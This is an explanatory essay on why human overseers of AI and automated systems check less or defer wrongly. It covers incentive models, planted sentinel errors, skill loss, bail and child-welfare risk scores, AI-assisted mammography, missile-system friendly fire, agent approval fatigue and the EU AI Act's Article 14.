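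Explanations seem to work better when they make the answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers when the mazes were hard to solve unaided. Feedback on whether people had been right may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. People working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when they received explanations and feedback, but tended to do worse than the better of the two when they received explanations without feedback. Because the studies also differed in other ways, an experiment would have to vary the feedback to confirm its effect.

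Confidence scores are meant to show people which advice deserves more weight. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed an AI more when it reported high confidence, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang and his colleagues suggested that people can correct an AI only if they have knowledge that it lacks. The radiologists also received CheXpert's advice as probabilities, and the middling ones misled them in cases where they should have relied on their own judgment.

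### Judging first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking them to give their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these designs reduced overreliance on AI compared with simply showing explanations, but that people liked the most effective ones least.

Experts are also affected by whether they see advice before or after making a judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. But deferring less is an improvement only if the advice is bad or people were giving it too much weight. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked some veterinary radiologists to record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often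 than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Judging first therefore seems to act like halving the AI's weight in the earlier table. This corrects for overlapping evidence in some cases but discards new evidence in others. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, where physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time in the final block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 48 participants, the difference could be chance. Forcing people to reflect doesn't reliably help without AI either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which forced reflection did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

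Simple warnings have had mixed results. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Errors did not fall significantly when students had a partner, saw the word "Verify" beside each prompt, or were told they must check every prompt. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of false prompts they obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not change how many events they missed when no prompt appeared.

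In another design, a formula combines the reviewer's probability with the AI's, so the reviewer doesn't have to weigh them. The reviewer records a probability before seeing the AI's, and the formula is fitted to past cases, as in the calculation that beat 86% of the radiologists. Fitting can account for how much the two sources overlap, which people find hard to judge. It requires past cases with trustworthy answers and must be repeated whenever the AI changes. Reviewers may also start to exaggerate their opinions if they know the formula will reduce the weight of those opinions.

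## Why people check less as a machine becomes more accurate

Reviewers have to form their own view before they can compare it with a machine's output, and that takes effort. If the machine is nearly always right, the effort seldom changes anything. Economists have worked out how much checking a self-interested reviewer will do in that position, and what an employer would have to pay to get more.

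### Paying for correct results

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the problem in 2025, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes it. In this model, an AI system gets an output wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e). If the output is wrong, the reviewer finds and corrects the error with probability q(e). The final result is therefore right with probability 1 − p + p·q(e).

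The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a reward R for each correct result. The reviewer picks the effort that maximises

R × [1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e)

In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. A little more effort then raises expected pay at the rate p × R and raises the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer stops where the two are equal:

e = p × R

The reviewer's effort, which can be at most 1, affects pay only when the machine errs, so the reward has to grow as errors become rarer to keep effort at the same level. Most of the reward pays for results that the machine would have got right anyway. The table shows the reward needed to keep effort at 0.5, in units where a completely thorough check costs the reviewer 0.5.

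| AI error rate | Reward per correct result | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Total pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Yin and colleagues call it incentive collapse.

In this model, checking less isn't a mistake and may even be best for everyone. Suppose an error does harm of 10 and the reviewer's reward is also 10. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer checks everything thoroughly and no errors get through. If the system improves to 5%, effort drops to 0.5 and 25 errors per 1,000 outputs get through, but the total of harm and effort falls from 500 to 375. The reviewer's interests conflict with everyone else's when an error does far more harm than the reward reflects. At a 0.1% error rate, an effort of 0.5 is the right amount only if an error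 does harm of 500, which equals the effort of a thousand thorough checks.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a rational firm might do instead of paying reviewers so much. It might delay using the better system, use it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A more attractive suggestion is to build systems with predictable weaknesses. If a system is wrong 1% of the time but all its errors fall in one tenth of its outputs, which reviewers can recognise, the error rate in that tenth is 10%, and a reward of 5 on those outputs is enough to keep reviewers checking them.

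### How far the result extends

Yin and colleagues proved that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, sustaining a given effort costs at least some constant divided by p. They also proved a weaker result for any rule that pays according to which results are correct, including spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must be at least

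C × ln(1/p)

where C depends on the effort required. This bound also grows without limit, but slowly. It triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

The theorem assumes that each additional unit of effort is harder for the reviewer than the last and catches fewer additional errors. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and the payment rule, puts the same effort into every task, and never earns less by getting more results right. These assumptions are fairly mild, but the requirement that pay can't be negative matters more. If an employer could fine the reviewer 500 for each error that got through, effort would be 0.5 at a 0.1% error rate, and a fee of 0.375 per output would cover the effort and the expected fines. But if a thorough check takes ten minutes, a fine of 500 is equivalent to about a month's work. Few people would accept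 those terms, and those who did would have a strong reason to hide mistakes.

The proof also assumes that one payment rule must work at every error rate. An employer that knows the rate can, in theory, do much better. If the rate is 0.1%, a bonus of 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs with no mistakes also makes 0.5 the reviewer's best level of effort, and it costs an average of 0.5 per output. But the employer must then find out whether all 1,000 outputs are right, which is the job it hired the reviewer to do. A reviewer who checks nothing would still win the bonus 37% of the time.

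### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors. The employer turns a share ρ of the tasks into sentinel items, cases with a known error, and pays a bonus B for each one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer doesn't know which tasks these are. With the same simple formulas, effort becomes

e = ρ × B

which does not depend on p. If 5% of the items are sentinels and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 however accurate the machine is. Out of 1,000 items, 50 contain planted errors and the reviewer corrects 25 of them, so the bonuses come to 250.

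That is far cheaper than paying 500 for every correct result, but the checking may still not be worth what it costs. At a 0.1% error rate, the 250 pays for correcting half a real error on average, so each real error caught costs about 500, plus the expense of making the sentinel items. The model also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If reviewers could only accept or reject, they could win every bonus by rejecting everything, so the employer would have to charge them for false alarms too. In Yin and colleagues' simulations, the method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by 70% to 80%, but the simulated reviewers chose their effort by formula, and real reviewers may not.

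Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Their effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to contain one. If they put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and if they can always tell the difference, it falls to zero. Yin and colleagues therefore favour reusing the system's real past mistakes over inventing new ones. Past mistakes look natural, but they include only those that somebody noticed, so a reviewer who works for the bonus has little reason to look for the kinds that everyone has missed.

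Many airports already do something similar. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, then tell the screener whether they caught it. The added images also make threats seem less rare, which should counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to work. So the incentive is mostly the risk of failing, with no bonus for success.

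At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats. Riz à Porta and his colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. On average, the screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. The 88% may therefore overstate how often screeners would catch a real weapon that someone had tried to hide.

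Planted items also influence what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. They missed fewer Ts when the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T. In a second experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the extra displays mostly helped people find whichever letter appeared in them more often. If an office plants only invented citations, its reviewers will probably improve mainly at spotting invented citations.

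### When accurate advice makes decisions worse

People choose what to find out, as well as how much effort to put into checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) uses rational inattention to show that correct advice can lower the quality of decisions even when the person uses it perfectly. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds, and can learn more about each patient at an information cost of κ = 1. The AI identifies every severe case without error but cannot tell the other two kinds apart.

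| Patient | Share | Benefit of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Mildly ill | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Unsuitable for treatment | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without the AI, investigating is worthwhile mainly because the patient might be severely ill, and the doctor also finds many of the mild cases by doing so. Once the AI has ruled out severe illness, the chance of gaining a benefit of 1 from finding a mild case no longer justifies the effort, so the doctor sends the remaining patients home without investigating. The average benefit per patient falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, but the doctor is still better off because the effort saved is worth 0.244 per patient.

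The example shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. Chen and colleagues also prove that it can't happen when there are only two possibilities, under a broad class of information costs that includes the entropy measure. Advice therefore won't cause this problem for reviewers who only have to decide whether an output is right or wrong, although a lower base rate can still make them miss more errors. But errors usually differ in kind and seriousness. If a tool reliably rules out dangerous instructions in an AI system's answers, reviewers could stop reading the answers and miss the ordinary factual mistakes they used to find while checking for dangerous instructions.

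### Recruiters with good and bad AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known experiment on this subject, randomly assigned 181 professional recruiters to work with a near-perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a right answer. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

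| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems "fell asleep" and did worse. The evidence that they did worse is thin. The difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the less accurate (75%) system did better, but the difference was only borderline significant. The two groups differed much more clearly in how much time they spent.

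Even so, the recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so it's hard to say that they had stopped paying attention. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that they would have done far better by following the AI every time, which would have made them right 85% of the time. Recruiters with the near-perfect system would also have done better by always following it, since they lost about 15 points by overriding it. Collins also notes that the instructions described the 85% system more favourably ("very well" rather than "well"), so the wording may have affected behaviour as much as the accuracy did. A replication could separate the two effects by giving both groups the same description except for the number.

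### Complacency and competing tasks

Psychologists had studied the same worry in aviation, where they used the word complacency for monitoring an automated system less than one should. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults, leaving the volunteers to handle any it missed. Volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose automation alternated every ten minutes between roughly 88% and 56% reliability caught about 82%. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures.

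So the volunteers were able to see the failures, but missed them because they were looking at something else. Whether they were complacent depends on how often they should have looked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some failures. To show complacency, they argued, researchers have to work out the best rate of looking and show that people look less often than that.

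The experiment suggests that a system that never seems to change is easy to neglect. Sentinel items might help, even without a bonus, by making the system look less dependable than it is. But people who distrust a good system will also reject more of its correct outputs.

### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer who is willing to check a machine's work may have lost the skill to do it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skills fade without practice, and an operator who takes over needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also warned that the operators of her day had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would not have done.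 The most successful automation might therefore need the most spending on training.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the same point about office work in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. People become expert by doing routine tasks, so a firm that automates its junior jobs also reduces the future supply of people who can check the machines. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since trained staff can leave. The argument is theoretical, and its importance depends on whether simulated practice can replace the routine work.

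Some skills survive lack of practice better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised either. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. These are the skills an overseer needs most. The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

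The most discussed clinical evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors there began using AI to spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. A six-point drop in so short a time is striking because all 19 doctors were experienced.

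Other possible explanations for the fall in detection make loss of skill less likely. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. In the second period, even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the original rate. AI of this kind usually raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. A doctor used to a machine pointing out polyps may also look less carefully without it, while still being able to find them.

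In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents, and that using them wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They may well be right, but some of the behaviour they describe can occur without any loss of ability. For example, an experienced developer who assumes that code is correct because it passes its tests is saving effort, and could probably still read the code.

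### Telling the causes apart

A low catch rate can come from weak incentives, misplaced trust or lost skill, and extending the simple model shows why it is hard to tell which. Suppose the reviewer believes the error rate is p̂, whatever it really is, and has skill s, so that effort e catches a share s × e of the errors. The reviewer now chooses an effort of p̂ × R × s, and the catch rate is

p̂ × R × s²

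Less skilled reviewers catch fewer errors both because they are worse at checking and because they have less reason to try. With a true error rate of 1%, a reward of 50 and a skill of 1, a reviewer with accurate beliefs catches half the errors. Any one of the following changes would reduce that to a quarter.

| Cause | Change | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentives | The reward falls from 50 to 25 | Reviewers know the error rate, and do as well as ever when a test rewards thorough checking |
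| Misplaced trust | Reviewers think the error rate is 0.5% | Their estimates are too low, and they check more once they learn the true rate |
| Lost skill | Skill falls from 1 to 0.71 | They do worse than they used to without the AI, even with good pay and plenty of time |

Records of time spent are useful but can't show which of the three causes is responsible, since all three reduce effort. An employer would also need to ask reviewers how often they think the system is wrong, and test them without it before introducing it and at intervals afterwards. A similar group that never uses the system should take the same tests, to show whether the cases or the workload have changed.

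Misplaced trust can make performance worse as a machine improves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint performance, because they do less on each project and complete more of them. If they overrate the AI, performance can fall over some range as it improves. If they underrate it, performance still improves, but more slowly.

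The simple model gives a similar result. With a reward of 5 and a 10% error rate, reviewers who know the rate catch half the errors, so 5% of final results are wrong. Suppose a new version makes errors 6% of the time. If reviewers know this, 4.2% of final results will be wrong. If the publicity convinces them that the rate is only 1%, they will hardly check at all, and 5.7% will be wrong. Telling them the true rate takes almost no effort if the employer has already measured it on its own cases.

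## Human review in deployed systems and in law

An employer can measure a system's error rate only if somebody learns which outputs were wrong. Courts and child protection agencies often cannot learn this, because their decisions affect the outcome. Evidence from these workplaces is therefore harder to interpret than laboratory evidence, but it comes from trained people making decisions with real consequences.

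### Judges with risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a score for how likely people convicted of nonviolent felonies were to reoffend. The state hoped to keep low scorers out of prison, but judges made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just low enough to qualify for a recommendation of diversion from prison or jail with those who scored slightly too high. The first group was 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion.

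Overall incarceration for these crimes stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges have long treated youth as grounds for leniency, while young people get higher risk scores because they are more likely to reoffend. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk accurately but given more weight to something else.

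Bail decisions are a cleaner test of prediction, because bail judges may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city where an algorithm recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

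Lenient judges release more defendants, so they see more misconduct than strict judges, whatever their skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. By this comparison, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

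The better judges had about as much experience as the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, which looks like the availability heuristic. The court could not reserve overrides for the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

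### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 700 of those are the same people.

| Defendants | Number | Number who commit misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 700 | 105 |
| Only the judge would release | 100 | 25 |
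| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |

The algorithm is better than the judge if the unknown number is below 25 and worse if it is above 25. Researchers could estimate that number from the record of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but the judge may have detained these 100 people because of something not in the data. Without further assumptions, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

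They narrowed this range by comparing judges. The court assigns cases almost at random, so judges see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. For example, if judges who release 80% of the defendants with scores below some cutoff see misconduct among 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it among 15%, extending the line to 100% gives 16%. This is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cutoff.

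This works well when some judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, because the line then needs little extrapolation. It also depends on judges aiming only to prevent misconduct. A judge who detains some people as punishment will look worse at prediction than they are, although the results were similar across types of defendant and misconduct.

### Screeners who noticed bad scores

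In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child-welfare hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score predicts whether a child will be the subject of another report or be removed from home. For children at the highest risk of removal, workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that a glitch had entered false zeros into the calculation, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

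De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the glitch to test whether workers followed the score blindly, and found that they did not. Of the cases that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to skip, workers investigated 66% overall but 57% of those flagged by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers' concerns were justified.

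"Correct" here means the score the tool would have shown without the glitch. The workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they were well placed to notice when the tool had missed part of the family's history. The result doesn't show that they could detect a flaw in the model itself, such as scoring poor families too high.

The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the tool's scores more closely than senior staff's decisions did. The less experienced screeners may have trusted the tool too much, or they may have sensibly recognized their own inexperience.

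A randomised trial elsewhere provides stronger evidence that such tools can help. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report on a sample of 4,681 in which teams of social workers saw a similar score for some families and not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or simply investigate more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on recent changes. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate depends on modelling because the trial had no algorithm-only group.

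Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, and when they disagreed with an extreme one, they said that it relied too much on old information. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. But the trial suggests that a score can improve decisions by changing what people look at, even if they don't follow it. Someone who measured only how far people move towards a machine's advice would miss such an improvement and conclude that the tool was useless.

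### A screening trial in which AI helped

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared this with a system in which AI sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The AI sent about 90% of mammograms to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two, which cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

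The trial randomised 105,934 women. According to the medical reference service epocrates, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that came to light between screenings count as missed in these detection rates. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026).

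That difference of 0.2 per 1,000 is small compared with the number of extra cancers found. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. The next screening might have caught some of the extra cancers in good time, and others might never have caused harm. Even so, matching two radiologists with little more than half the work is a clear success. Because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the software.

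Several things may explain why this went better than bail. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it, and a biopsy usually settles whether the suspicion was right, whereas a bail judge gets a numerical prediction and may never learn whether detention was necessary. The AI in the trial also decided how many people read each mammogram, so part of the benefit didn't depend on anyone weighing its advice correctly. The trial did not vary these features separately, so nobody knows which mattered most. AI may also help without radiologists seeing its advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, in which radiologists never saw the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader that could refer a mammogram for discussion, and this worked better than conventional double reading.

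### Two missile systems

Organisations can also use nearly identical machines very differently. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles, and both can leave firing to people or fire automatically unless someone intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services train and direct the people in charge of these systems.

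Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for the Patriot missile system, and critics said that training relied on rote drills rather than judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system needed a person's approval to fire, and the person gave it. Requiring someone to confirm each shot gives little protection if that person has learned to confirm quickly and trust the system.

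The US Navy has several sailors identify each aircraft and teaches them that the equipment can fail. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported it as military and descending.

The Army's operators trusted their machine too much and the Navy's crew trusted theirs too little, as one might expect from how each service ran its system. A handful of disasters can't show which approach is safer, because that depends on how often each led to the right decision. The Army had a reason for its default, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time for several people to confer.

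### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents carry out many steps on a user's behalf and often ask for permission. The user has to oversee the agent while pursuing their own goal. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern they and others call approval fatigue.

A high approval rate is very weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself, though it is often treated as a sign of fatigue. The careful reviewer in the running example approves 93.5% of outputs and catches 16 of the 20 that are wrong. A user who refused 6.5% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one of the 20. If only one request in 1,000 deserved refusal, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9%. People also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds about the task.

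A developer would learn more from comparing requests of different kinds. Someone who approves deleting a database as readily and quickly as reading a file is probably not paying attention, although they may have good reason to trust the agent with both. Sentinel items would test attention more directly.

"Fatigue" may also be the wrong explanation. A user who isn't tired may stop reading because almost every request is harmless. In that case a rest won't help, but fewer requests might. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad and 900 are plainly harmless. If it stops asking about those 900, one in five of the remaining requests will be bad, instead of one in 50. The developer then has to be right about which requests are harmless, because nobody will be checking them.

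### The overseer in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, providers must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, and it is the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias.

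The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers have since moved to delay the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation in the Act's history for singling out automation bias. They suggest that the choice makes sense if lawmakers object less to human error than to machines taking over decisions from people. But awareness of automation bias could make some overseers perform worse. The radiologists who worked with CheXpert already gave its advice too little weight, and most of the bail judges did harm by overriding the algorithm. Warning them about trusting machines too much would probably encourage them to rely on the machines even less.

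Article 14 also treats the problem as mainly one of awareness. Skitka's students obeyed fewer false prompts after learning about automation bias, but missed just as many events that the system failed to announce. Workload, time pressure and accountability also matter, and the employer, not the provider, controls them. Article 26 requires employers and other deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles together should oblige both providers and deployers to address it.

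Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. One bad approval doesn't prove automation bias, so a court would need a record of many decisions and probably an expert to interpret them. It would also need to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, it falls short at 75%. But the difference is one candidate, and an overseer could reasonably decide the process was fair.

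The policy scholar Ben Green made a more basic objection in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and submit both to public review.

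The child-welfare studies are a partial reply, because they show trained people using a tool well and catching some of its mistakes. But the bail study shows the opposite for most judges, which strengthens Green's case for testing each use before relying on oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier reply with a legal argument that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider can't comply just by printing a warning about automation bias.

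The General Data Protection Regulation, another EU law, restricts fully automated decisions about people. The EU's top court held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even if an employee formally decides on the loan. Applied more widely, that test would make it harder to justify a flawed system by adding a person who always agrees with it.

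### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system they barely control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. The pilots did make mistakes, but Kahn and colleagues note that a flurry of warnings had made it very hard to work out what was happening.

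Fear of blame also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. In a natural experiment on bail, the economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and suggests that judges felt less exposed to blame if the decision turned out badly. Virginia's risk score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average after judges began to use it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Fear of blame can also make judges more likely to detain defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

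Suppose an official suffers a personal loss of 2 when things go badly after following a machine's advice, and 10 when they go badly after overriding it. A self-interested official will override only if following the advice is more than five times as likely to end badly as overriding it. Allegheny County created a milder version of this imbalance by requiring a supervisor's approval to dismiss some high-scoring cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of the glitch, found a slight automation bias in those cases. An employer could correct the imbalance by reviewing bad outcomes the same way whether or not the official followed the advice, and by asking in each case what the official could have known at the time.

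## Inferring a person's goals from biased behaviour

A judge who detains a defendant for fear of blame makes the same ruling as a judge who thinks the defendant is dangerous. This makes it hard for an AI system to learn what judges value by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to act in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from a person's actions. It appeals to developers because goals are hard to write down and behaviour is easy to record.

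Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires an assumption about how people choose actions given their goals. Most methods assume either that people always choose the best action or that they follow the logit rule, under which they are more likely to choose better actions. Neither assumption allows for systematic mistakes, so an observer who relies on either one interprets such mistakes as preferences.

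### The check that never happens

Suppose a thorough check takes a reviewer 6 units of effort when they do it and brings 10 units of benefit later. The reviewer has a present bias and halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. Today, checking tomorrow looks worthwhile, because 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. But tomorrow the effort will be immediate and only the benefit will be halved. The check will then be worth −6 + 5 = −1, so the reviewer will put it off again.

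An observer who knows the effort involved and assumes the reviewer is rational will conclude that the reviewer values the check at less than 6. Allowing for noise doesn't correct this error. With λ = 1, the reviewer does the check on 27% of days, and a logit model without present bias fits that figure exactly with a benefit of 5. More data will only make the observer more confident in the wrong estimate. An AI assistant that relied on that estimate might stop sending reminders.

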